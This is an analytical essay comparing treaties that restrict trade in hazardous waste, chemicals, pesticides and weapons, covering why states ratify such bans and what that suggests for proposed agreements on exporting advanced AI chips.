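Exporters refused to sell drones and centrifuges to buyers who wanted them, but rules that protect the importing country can give its government a say in what it imports. The Basel Convention applies this principle, called prior informed consent, to hazardous waste, and the Rotterdam Convention applies it to chemicals and pesticides. An amendment to the Basel Convention goes further and forbids some exports even if the importing state wants them.

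### A waste shipment under the Basel Convention

Suppose a Kenyan company wants to ship used lead batteries to a smelter in India, with a stop in Oman. All three countries belong to the Basel Convention. The treaty text, in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, sets out the rules for such a shipment.

If a company wants to ship waste batteries from Kenya through Oman to a smelter in India, Kenya's government first notifies the Indian and Omani authorities in writing, or makes the company do so. India can agree, agree with conditions, refuse or ask for more information. Kenya may not let the batteries leave until it has confirmation of India's written consent and of a contract that requires the smelter to treat them safely. Oman normally has to consent too, though a transit country can waive this requirement. A company that regularly sends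 the same waste by the same route can get a single approval that covers its shipments for up to 12 months.

A movement document then travels with the batteries, and everyone who takes charge of them signs it. The smelter has to tell the exporter and the Kenyan authorities when the batteries arrive and again when it has finished processing them. If they hear nothing, the exporter or the Kenyan authorities must alert India. This should reveal a missing container, provided someone in Nairobi is keeping track.

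If the smelter can't treat the batteries as agreed, and nobody can arrange another safe solution, Kenya has to make sure the exporter takes them back within 90 days of India reporting the problem. The limit is 30 days if the exporter shipped them illegally, for example by lying about the contents. If the Indian importer broke the rules, India has to deal with the waste.

Even if India consents, Kenya must stop the shipment if it has reason to believe the smelter would handle the batteries unsafely. If India bans imports of a type of waste, every other party must stop its companies from sending it. A country with few customs inspectors can therefore get some help from the exporting country's inspectors.

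Parties to the Basel Convention may not trade hazardous waste with non-parties unless they have a separate agreement with equally strong environmental standards. This matters mainly for the United States, which signed the Convention but never ratified it. American companies can still trade waste with Canada and other rich countries under such agreements.

The procedure can be slow because the importing state has no deadline for its reply. In 2025 Russia proposed a 90-day limit. South Africa, Nigeria, Brazil and Ethiopia supported it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 May 2025* (2025), but the EU, Britain and Japan said it would not do enough about the main problems. Zambia and India insisted that silence should never count as consent. Their condition is a sensible safeguard for an understaffed ministry, although it can leave an honest recycler waiting for months.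 The parties postponed the decision.

Returning waste can take far longer than the treaty allows. In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company sent the Philippines 103 containers that it had labelled as recyclable plastic. Many contained household rubbish, including used nappies. Canada took back 69 of the containers in 2019, after the Philippines had recalled its ambassador.

### How the Rotterdam Convention handles chemicals

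A country can ban a pesticide on its own farms and still let factories make it for export. Suppose Norway does this with a weedkiller and a company wants to sell it to Ghana. Norway has to report its ban to the Convention's secretariat and send Ghana an export notification before the first shipment each year. The company can then ship the weedkiller without Ghana's agreement.

Ghana gets stronger protection if the Convention lists the chemical. The process normally starts when countries in two different regions report that they have banned or severely restricted it. A committee of experts checks their reports and can recommend listing, then all the parties decide. A developing country can also propose listing a pesticide that causes problems under local conditions. Chad proposed a form of fenthion that farmers use against quelea, birds that eat grain crops.

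Once a chemical is listed, each party files an import response that accepts the chemical, refuses it or sets conditions. Exporting countries must make their companies comply with the response. A country that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for its own market, so Ghana could not use a refusal to protect a local manufacturer.

Many governments have not filed all their responses. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the EU asked for the missing ones at the 2025 meeting. Switzerland said there that its system now sends importing countries automatic reminders and confirmation links. This seems an easy improvement for others to copy.

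### Chrysotile asbestos and the power to block

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a cheap mineral fibre that builders in many developing countries still use in cement roofs and pipes. The World Health Organization recognises it as a cause of cancer. Parties to the Rotterdam Convention agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria for listing, but listing requires consensus, so one state can block it.

The objecting countries have changed over time. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). In 2015 they were Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe, according to *Russia helps block export restriction on asbestos* (Larson, 2015). Canada dropped its opposition after its asbestos mines had closed, which suggests that the science was not the main obstacle.

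At the 2025 meeting, 34 delegations, including Malaysia, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Brazil, spoke in favour of listing chrysotile. Six countries opposed it, which was enough to postpone the listing again. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Belarus and India said chrysotile was important to their economies.

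The parties can outvote objectors on some other matters. The Wire Science reported that they voted 120 to six in 2019 to create a compliance procedure. In 2023 some parties proposed a new list for blocked chemicals, which would apply only to countries that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

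Governments can still ban asbestos when a listing is blocked, but exporting countries have no treaty duty to enforce the ban, and importers miss out on official guidance about the risks. HRonlinePH's *Labor and Environmental Groups Demand Listing of Chrysotile Asbestos in Rotterdam Convention* (2023) reports that trade unionists and environmental groups in the Philippines appealed for the listing that year. At the 2025 meeting, the campaign group Solidar Suisse and some unions argued that the asbestos industry presents the failure to list chrysotile as a sign that it is safe to use.

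Controls on pesticides face similar opposition, partly from countries that import them. The draft meeting report of the Rotterdam Convention (2025) records objections that paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller, has no affordable replacement and that controls would hurt small farmers. Guatemala, Ecuador and Paraguay were among the opponents. Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* quotes a Kenyan campaigner who said that trade should never come before people and complained of 12 years of delay.

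Listing does not ban a pesticide, but Brazil explains the opposition by saying that an international guideline treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and that private certification schemes then forbid farmers to use them. A coffee grower could lose a certificate, and perhaps a European customer, for using a chemical that remains legal. Observers at the meeting replied that the main schemes already treat the disputed chemicals as hazardous. A study on the Convention's website also found no conclusive evidence that listing affected pesticide prices or trade.

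Exporters can seek an importing country's consent without waiting for the treaty to require it. EU law requires explicit consent for more chemicals than the Convention lists, according to legalblog.ie's *Hazardous Cross-Border [EU]*. The EU told the 2025 meeting that it already required such consent for the pesticides chlorpyrifos and iprodione, and that the system worked well.

### The Ban Amendment and the Bamako Convention

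Many developing countries thought the Basel consent procedure was too weak, because a poor government might accept dangerous waste for money and a corrupt official might approve it. In 1995 the parties adopted the Ban Amendment, which took effect in December 2019. It forbids EU countries, members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and Liechtenstein to export hazardous waste to any other country, whether for disposal or recycling. The ban binds only the countries that have accepted it.

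| Rule | What it forbids | Can the importing state allow the shipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Basel consent procedure | Hazardous-waste shipments without written consent | Yes, unless the exporting state expects unsafe handling |
| Rotterdam listing | Exports that go against an import response | Yes |
| Ban Amendment | Hazardous-waste exports from listed richer states to others | No |
| Bamako Convention | Hazardous-waste imports into Africa from non-members | No |

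The amendment does not ban a good deal of the waste trade. It doesn't cover household rubbish or most plastic waste, which the Basel Convention puts in a separate category. It also allows exports of used goods that still work, so a trader may be able to ship broken computers by labelling them as working second-hand goods. Developing countries can still send hazardous waste to each other or to rich countries, subject to consent.

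Whether the export ban covers a country depends on its membership of a group, not on the quality of its facilities. A German company can send hazardous waste to Türkiye, with consent, because Türkiye belongs to the OECD. It may not send the waste to Singapore, which is richer but not a member, even if the plant there is excellent.

African governments had already adopted their own ban in 1991, after several scandals over toxic waste from Europe. Members of the Bamako Convention must prohibit all imports of hazardous waste from non-members and treat such imports as a crime. They also refuse radioactive waste, as well as chemicals banned in the country that made them. Members may still trade hazardous waste with each other, using a consent procedure like Basel's.

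The Bamako Convention has not always kept waste out. In 2006 a tanker chartered by the trading company Trafigura delivered toxic waste to Côte d'Ivoire, a party to the convention, and a local contractor dumped it around Abidjan. More than 100,000 people sought medical help. The ban gave the authorities grounds to prosecute, but it was of little use at the port without officials who could test the waste.

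### Measured effects on the waste trade

The most detailed evidence on the Basel rules comes from *Waste of Effort?* (Kellenberg and Levinson, 2013), which uses UN records of trade in 60 categories of waste and scrap for 124 countries from 1988 to 2008. Recorded trade in these categories grew from 45 million tons in 1992 to 221 million in 2008, so to measure the rules' effect, Kellenberg and Levinson had to estimate how much countries would have shipped without them.

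The study tested whether rich countries sent less waste to poorer ones after accepting the Ban Amendment. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them.

| Comparison | Estimated change in waste shipments |
|---|---|
| Allowing for economic size, distance and similar factors | 33% lower |
| Also allowing for anything that changed in each country each year | 33% lower |
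| Also comparing each pair of countries with itself over time | About 15% lower, but not statistically significant |

The last comparison is the most convincing because it tests whether a country's exports fell after it accepted the ban. If Denmark had always sent little waste to India and then accepted the ban, the first comparison could wrongly attribute its low exports to the ban. Kellenberg and Levinson conclude that the ban had no effect on rich exporters. That is slightly too strong, because their estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest reduction.

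They did find one clear effect. In 20 categories that were more likely to be hazardous, imports from rich countries were 44% lower after a poorer importing country accepted the ban. These governments were apparently limiting imports they didn't want, which may not have required a treaty. But a treaty can help such a country by making exporters respect its decision.

Joining the Basel Convention may even have increased some trade. For the same 20 categories, shipments between two countries were about 48% higher once both had joined. One likely reason is that the rule against trade with non-parties stops applying between them when the second country joins. *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements* (Deltas and Thakur, 2023) studies the Convention as a trade club, where access to other members' markets gives countries a reason to join.

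Kellenberg and Levinson also tested whether exporters got round the ban by sending waste through rich countries that had not accepted the ban, and found no sign of this. However, trade records don't show smuggled waste or waste declared as second-hand goods, so the test covers only legal rerouting.

Their data have other weaknesses. The trade categories mix hazardous and harmless waste. A crushed car, for example, is hazardous if it still contains oil but not if it was drained first. The dates on which countries accepted the ban are an imperfect guide to when it applied to them, because EU law imposed it on every member state from 1998. And the figures stop 11 years before the ban took effect internationally in 2019, so they can't show what has happened since.

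### Where plastic waste went after China's ban

Displacement is easier to see in China's ban on plastic waste, because China had bought so much of what was traded. It stopped accepting household plastic waste in January 2018 and industrial plastic scrap by the end of that year, but companies could still import recycled plastic pellets. Some Chinese recyclers moved to Southeast Asia, did the polluting part of the work there, and shipped the pellets back to China.

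According to official data, China imported about 7.3 million tonnes of plastic waste in 2016 and only about 50,000 tonnes in 2018. Malaysia's imports tripled over the same period, to about 870,000 tonnes, and Thailand's also rose sharply. Unlicensed plants in Malaysia burned plastic they could not sell, and nearby residents complained of fumes and breathing problems.

Malaysia's increase of roughly 580,000 tonnes was about 8% of what China stopped taking. Other countries took some of the rest, but total trade in plastic waste also fell by about half, so exporting countries had to recycle, bury or burn the remainder themselves. If the receiving countries together took a quarter of China's lost imports, each tonne would have had to do four times as much harm as it did in China for the harm abroad to be as great as before. That is possible for waste burned in the open. Even if the total harm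 fell, a town in Malaysia that had not had the problem before would be worse off.

The receiving countries soon introduced their own restrictions. By January 2020 Malaysia had sent back about 3,700 tonnes of plastic waste to 13 countries, including France, Britain and the United States. Thailand banned plastic waste imports from 2025. The Basel parties also extended the consent procedure, starting in 2021, to dirty and mixed plastic waste, but not to clean, sorted plastic for recycling. A 2024 EU law bans plastic waste exports to countries outside the OECD from 21 November 2026.

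China's ban shows that an importing country can protect itself quickly without a treaty. But its neighbours had no warning system and few spare inspectors, so waste reached them faster than they could respond. They would probably have benefited more from notice of where exporters planned to send the waste next than from another declaration against dumping.

### Exports of banned pesticides

European countries have long exported pesticides that their own farmers are not allowed to use. In 2018 EU members, then including Britain, approved exports of more than 81,000 tonnes, according to the campaign groups Public Eye and Unearthed. The groups took the figure from official export notifications, which record planned amounts, so actual shipments may have been smaller. Paraquat from a British factory made up a large share.

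France tried to stop this trade with a law that, since January 2022, has forbidden companies to make, store or ship pesticide products containing substances the EU has rejected on health or environmental grounds. But the ban covers only finished products, not pure active substances, so a French factory can still sell the chemical to a company in Brazil that mixes it into a spray. A decree also allowed exports of products whose EU approval had lapsed because the manufacturer did not apply to renew it.

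Public Eye and Unearthed found that French authorities approved exports of about 7,400 tonnes of banned pesticides in the first nine months of 2022. Gaps in the law, including one for pure substances, allowed most of these exports. A company could also mix its products in another European country that still allowed the exports. Closing the gap for pure substances would be fairly simple, but stopping companies from moving production would need an EU-wide rule.

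The pesticide industry had challenged the law before France's Constitutional Council, arguing that countries where the products were legal would buy them from foreign competitors. The Council upheld the ban in January 2020 and said lawmakers may consider the harm that French products do abroad. It did not have to decide whether the ban would reduce that harm. For an old chemical such as paraquat, which Chinese factories make in large amounts, the industry was probably right that most buyers could find another seller.

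### The dispute over bans

Supporters of bans point to weak inspection. A consent system works only if an official can read the notification, judge whether a plant is safe and say no to someone offering money. Under a ban, the official only has to recognise hazardous waste and see where it came from. Jim Puckett of the Basel Action Network, quoted in NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Global ban on exporting hazardous waste to developing countries becomes law* (2019), praised the Ban Amendment because it "boldly legislates against a free-trade in environmental costs and harm."

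African governments still support this approach. In 2025 Ghana, speaking for the African region, urged countries to implement the Ban Amendment and called for closer cooperation between the Basel and Bamako conventions. Malaysia's environment minister said in 2019 that her country would not be the world's dumping ground. The rules are meant to protect these countries, so their governments' positions make it hard to argue that all bans are imposed by rich countries.

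Opponents of a total ban call it paternalistic when the importing country has a suitable plant and wants the waste. In the early 1990s India's delegates asked rich countries to keep their own waste, but later in the decade Indian officials defended imports by recyclers with proper facilities. In 2025 the Democratic Republic of the Congo, backed by Senegal, asked chemical exporters for more detailed information and for respect for importing countries' sovereignty. The two countries wanted the means to decide for themselves, which an export ban does not provide.

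Waste imports also bring income. Old batteries contain lead and old computers contain copper and gold, and collecting them is one of the few jobs open to some poor people in cities such as Accra. Economists generally see waste trade as useful if the importing country regulates it well, and Kellenberg and Levinson treat restrictions as a second-best answer for countries that can't regulate it well. But the income and the harm often go to different people. A dealer can profit while his workers and their children breathe in the lead, so the government's consent doesn't mean that the people at risk have consented.

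The objection that bans encourage illegal trade is the hardest to assess because nobody knows how large that trade is. Exporters may relabel waste to evade a ban, but they may also do so to avoid a slow and expensive consent procedure. The Canadian containers reached Manila when no ban covered the route, and Kellenberg and Levinson found no evidence that large amounts of waste were rerouted through other rich countries. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much weaker than campaigners on either side tend to suggest.

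Judging plants by their quality would meet some of these objections. From May 2027, the EU's 2024 law will require waste exporters to pay for independent audits of the foreign plants they use. The Ban Amendment could similarly exempt hazardous waste sent to audited plants in countries that ask for the exemption. Singapore could then accept waste it can handle, while a country with few inspectors could keep the full ban. Exporters might choose lenient auditors, so the importing government should have a say in the choice.

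## Whether states ratify total prohibitions

Nearly every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phases out a class of industrial chemicals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans an entire type of weapon. The Ban Amendment on hazardous waste, however, took 24 years to enter into force, which seems to support a common criticism of strict bans, that governments won't ratify them. Much of the difference comes from what a country loses by staying out.

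### From signature to compliance

Negotiators first adopt a treaty's text, which governments can then sign. A country that signs shows support and should not undermine the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't yet have to carry out the terms. It accepts that duty by ratifying the treaty, usually after its parliament approves. A country that never signed can join later by accession, which has the same effect. The treaty enters into force when enough countries have ratified, and it then binds only those that have ratified or acceded. A country can still break a treaty it has ratified.

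The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, shows that countries can sign a treaty without ratifying it, or ratify it without meeting its targets. The United States signed but never ratified the Protocol, which entered into force in 2005 without US participation. Canada ratified it, but its emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target (Scott Barrett, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, 2008). China and India also joined, but the Protocol did not require them to cut emissions, so a treaty can have many parties that gave up nothing by joining.

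### When a treaty enforces itself

No outside authority can make a sovereign country join a treaty or keep to it. A treaty enforces itself only if its members do better inside than they would by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two mathematical models to study when countries would join and comply out of self-interest. He found that treaties can do little to protect a shared resource when many countries use it. Each country gets cleaner air, for example, whether or not it helps pay for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others.

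Barrett's 2008 article adds that a treaty must attract enough members, get them to comply and still demand a substantial change in behaviour. These aims conflict. Once the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan ratified it only after obtaining easier terms. These concessions added members but weakened the treaty.

One solution is to forbid members to trade with outsiders. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on Barrett's later work, describes a model of this kind. To illustrate, suppose 21 countries make a chemical that pollutes the air they all share. A country that stops making it loses 8 units of income but gains 2 from cleaner air, for a net loss of 6. Each of the other 20 countries also gains 2. Without a trade rule, no country would stop,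 even though all would be much better off if everyone did.

Now suppose a country gains 1 unit from trading with each of the others, and a treaty forbids trade between members and outsiders. A country that joins keeps its trade with the other members but pays the net cost of 6. A country that stays out can trade only with other outsiders. The cleaner air that other countries provide doesn't affect the choice, because a country gets it either way.

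| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 20 | Stay out |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | Stay out |
| 13 | 7 | 7 | No difference |
| 14 | 8 | 6 | Join |
| 20 | 14 | 0 | Join |

A country gains by joining once at least 14 others have joined. In general, it gains when the number of other members exceeds (*N* − 1)/2 + *c*/(2*g*), where *N* is the number of countries, *c* is the net cost of joining and *g* is the value of trade with one country. Here, that threshold is 10 + 3 = 13.

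A world where everyone joins and a world where no one does are both stable, so the main difficulty is getting enough countries to move together. Barrett (2016) argues that the international system is very good at coordination and very bad at enforcement. A treaty can help by entering into force only after 15 countries have ratified it, so that none bears the costs while there are few other members. Each country's duties then depend on others accepting them too, as Barrett explains in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009). Payments can also help by lowering the number of members needed. If a fund pays each member 4 units, the net cost of joining falls to 2, and joining is worthwhile once 12 others have joined.

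The trade ban works only if members gain by applying it. In the example, a member gives up 1 unit of trade for every outsider it shuts out. It will do this willingly if it would otherwise lose more than that to what Barrett calls leakage, in which factories in the outsider's territory take over the production that members had stopped. A member that would lose 2 units per outsider to leakage gains 1 by applying the ban, but a member that would lose only half a unit is worse off applying it and will look for exceptions.

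A believable threat may never have to be carried out. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO judges ruled against them. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to begin. The Kyoto Protocol's penalty was much weaker. A country that missed its target was supposed to make deeper cuts in the next period, but it could first insist on a generous limit for that period.

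*Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* uses similar models to show that trade penalties can also impede cooperation, because they make it cheaper for a committed country to act alone. Other countries may then be content to let it do so.

### Who ratified the Ban Amendment

The Ban Amendment has no fund and no penalty for states that do not join it. The Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* confirms that rich countries that have not accepted the amendment need not stop their exports.

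Developing countries had wanted a ban in the original 1989 treaty. According to *Country Status*, by the Basel Action Network, which campaigned for the ban, the United States and some other developed countries repeatedly blocked it. The parties agreed on a ban in 1994, but opponents said that an ordinary decision was not legally binding, so the parties adopted the ban again by consensus in September 1995, this time as an amendment. Canada, Japan and Australia were already parties by then, but none of them has ratified the amendment.

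A dispute over counting added to the delay. The Convention requires three-quarters of the parties to accept an amendment, but it was unclear whether that meant the parties in 1995 or those at the time of counting. In 2011 the parties settled on 1995, which set the threshold at 66 of 87 countries, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019). Croatia provided the last acceptance needed in September 2019, and the amendment entered into force on 5 December. By then 97 parties had accepted it, but 31 of them had joined the Convention too late to count. Under the other method, the amendment would have needed 141 acceptances and still wouldn't be in force.

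The amendment now has 104 parties, including the EU, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention*. Comparing that list with the Basel Action Network's count of 191 parties to the Convention shows which groups have accepted the amendment.

| Group | Countries | Ratified | Some that have not |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | 27 | 27 | None |
| OECD members outside the EU | 16 | 9 | Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, United States |
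| Liechtenstein | 1 | 1 | None |
| Other parties to the Basel Convention | 147 | 66 | India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Russia, Singapore, Vietnam |

Of the countries whose exports the ban restricts, 84% have ratified it, compared with 45% of the rest. The ban sets no express rights or duties for importing countries, so they had little to gain by ratifying once the amendment was in force, and the lower figure doesn't mean that most developing countries oppose it. More than half the members of the Bamako Convention, Africa's own ban on waste imports, have not ratified the amendment.

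The first figure is largely due to the EU, which imposed the ban on its members by law from 1998. EU waste rules also bind Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and Britain ratified while it was an EU member. Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica ratified before they joined the OECD, when the amendment did not yet restrict them. Outside the EU, only Switzerland, Türkiye and Mexico accepted the ban while they were in the OECD and no EU rule already imposed it on them. But European governments chose to write the ban into EU law, so some rich exporters accepted it without being paid. They probably lost less by doing so than they would by giving up a valuable export.

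Opposition can also fade. Basel Action Network's *Long Awaited Global Ban on Exporting Hazardous Waste to Developing Countries* (2019) listed Mexico and Brazil among the notable countries that had not ratified the amendment. Mexico ratified it in 2022 and Brazil in 2023. The United States can't accept the amendment unless it first joins the Convention.

### How the Montreal Protocol won over China and India

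In September 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. It first limited and later banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of them got ten extra years to comply. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the Protocol's entry into force in January 1989, and a later change banned exports to them from 1993. The restrictions also covered some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators.

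China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. Neither had caused much of the damage to the ozone layer, but both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators, and they did not want to pay Western companies for expensive substitutes. They asked for money and access to the technology. India wanted a guarantee that companies would share it, but Western governments said they could not force private firms to share their patents.

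The parties reached a compromise in London in June 1990. They created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The revised text also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on money and technology. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Indian companies later complained about the price of the new technology, so the promise of technology worked less well than the promise of money. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007.

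The Protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member. Barrett thinks the trade restrictions changed countries' behaviour without anyone having to impose them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market left to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, much as in the example with 21 countries. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992, apparently to protect that trade.

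It is hard to say whether the money or the threat did more to persuade China and India. Both stayed out when the Protocol included trade restrictions and extra time but no fund, which suggests the money was necessary. But they joined shortly before the 1993 export ban, so the fund alone might not have been enough.

The grace period contributed to smuggling. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production and imports by the end of 1995, while factories in China and India could legally continue until 2010. Car owners in the United States still needed CFCs for old air conditioners, and smugglers supplied them, often labelling new CFCs as recycled. Russia missed its deadline and was another important source until other governments paid to close its factories. Rough estimates put the illegal trade in the mid-1990s at about 15,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year, no more than 4% of the roughly one million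 tonnes the world had used annually before the treaty.

Cheating also continued after 2010. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and Chinese officials inspected factories. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* treats the Protocol as a success for broad cooperation. That seems fair, since smuggling and illegal production slowed the phase-out but did not come close to cancelling it.

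### Chemical and nuclear weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a trade penalty for non-members. Since it entered into force in April 1997, it has banned members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and from sending the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-members. Since April 2000, it has also banned members from trading a second group of chemicals with non-members. This group includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also useful in making inks. For a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, exporters need only a certificate of peaceful use from the buyer's government.

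This probably helped in Washington. American chemical companies supported ratification and warned that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it entered into force. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles, had both helped negotiate the text, and Western governments later helped pay to destroy Russia's weapons.

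The Convention had 193 parties in 2025. Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, so losing access to some industrial chemicals was unlikely to persuade it to join. Syria joined in 2013 after a nerve gas attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. International investigators found that its forces had used chemical weapons again after it joined.

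The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 prohibits nuclear weapons only for some of its members. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, all members promise "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-armed states promise to negotiate disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the treaty, but countries without nuclear weapons, including Mexico, pressed for the promise on technology.

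The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties if one counts North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. The treaty has been effective at keeping countries that could do without nuclear weapons from deciding to seek them, but it has not persuaded the most determined countries to forgo them.

Many developing countries say that supplier clubs break the treaty's promise to share technology. For years, non-members had an easier deal in one respect. They could buy a reactor by accepting inspections of that reactor, while members had to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The main suppliers closed this gap in 1992, but in 2008 they exempted India. Although the exemption put more Indian reactors under inspection, by Barrett's logic it was a bad precedent because it made staying out of the treaty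 less of a disadvantage.

The complaint is only partly fair. The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency supports cancer treatment and farming projects in many poor countries, most of which could not afford a nuclear power station anyway. But the treaty doesn't specify any sum or equipment, so a country has no clear way to show that it has received too little. The Montreal fund was easier to judge because it paid for specific projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory.

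Frustration with the promise on disarmament led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for it, and it entered into force in January 2021 after 50 had ratified it. Members may never possess, transfer or receive nuclear weapons, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that by early December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all nine boycotted the first review conference.

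The prohibition treaty offers nuclear-armed states no payment and does not threaten their trade. Many supporters hope instead to make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time. Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign that promoted the treaty, says the conference influenced a new British inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and wider compensation for victims in France. It is hard to tell whether the conference caused either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that opponents worry the treaty could weaken the older treaty.

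### Consent and compensation

| Prohibition | Parties | Did the countries giving something up accept the terms? | Cost of staying out | Payment for joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 198 | Yes, after the 1990 changes | Lost trade in CFCs and some products | A fund for developing countries |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Mostly | Lost trade in some chemicals | Some help with destroying weapons |
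| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191 | Mostly, but not the most determined | Small at first | A vague promise of technology |
| Ban Amendment | 104 | The EU did, but several other rich countries did not | None | None |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty | 75 | No | None | None |

States do ratify total prohibitions. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that countries rarely accept a ban written by others on something valuable they want to keep, unless staying out harms them or joining benefits them. The nuclear prohibition treaty fits this claim best. The Ban Amendment fits it in part, since seven rich countries still refuse a ban that developing countries pushed for.

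Having a say in the terms seems to matter even without full compensation. The United States and Russia agreed to destroy their chemical weapons under a treaty they had helped to write, and the EU put the waste ban into its own law. China and India rejected the 1987 version of the Montreal Protocol but joined after helping to change it. Compensation is most useful when a country has to give up something its economy needs, and money for identified costs is more convincing than a general promise to share technology.

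The US government can refuse to sell AI chips without a treaty. A treaty becomes necessary when several suppliers have to hold back together, because each might sell what the others refuse. If suppliers also wanted recipient countries to promise not to buy from anyone else, those countries could reasonably ask for guaranteed access or money in return, as China and India did when asked to phase out the CFCs used in refrigerators under the Montreal Protocol.

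### Treaties missing from the comparison

Five treaties are too few to show which feature led states to ratify. The Montreal Protocol combined a fund, a grace period and a trade penalty, and Barrett acknowledges that conditions were unusually favourable. Substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the substitutes, and the risk of skin cancer gave rich countries a strong reason to act. A fund might achieve much less in a ban on a product that countries need more and cannot replace.

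These treaties also got far enough for governments to ratify them. Lists of ratifications omit drafts that negotiators abandoned, and negotiators often soften a treaty to gain members, as they did with Kyoto. Counting the abandoned drafts would probably make strict bans look less popular. Knowing which countries rejected each draft and what they wanted instead would be even more useful, but negotiators often discuss this in private.

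Other missing cases support the opposite conclusion. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly 190 parties even though it has no inspections and does not ban trade with non-parties, so a penalty is not always necessary. But a ban that nobody checks is easier to ratify. The Soviet Union was an original party and ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

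## Proposed AI export regimes compared with earlier ones

No treaty governs exports of advanced AI, but researchers have drafted several. The preamble of an early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), urges all states to help prevent AI catastrophes and to monitor advanced hardware. Later proposals give more detail on who would get the chips. Most are meant to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Protecting a country from harmful imported AI products is a separate problem, and EU law is the best place to look for an answer.

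### Proposals to stop powerful AI from spreading

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country that fails international safety checks. To pass, a country would need its own rules for frontier AI and a way to track its chips. A new agency would set the standards and help check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

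The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so it would not affect phones and laptops. It would need only a few active members, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that countries could not hold out for long by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date within a few years.

Under Belfield's proposal, Malawi would need a frontier-AI regulator before it could import many chips, although no company there is likely to train a frontier model. Several countries could probably share a regulator. In return, the new agency would promote training, computing infrastructure and joint projects, but Belfield gives no amounts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of technology has the same weakness. Belfield also mentions French proposals for a €500 million public-interest fund and a "1% AI" scheme to pay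 for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Both are much closer to the payments that helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol.

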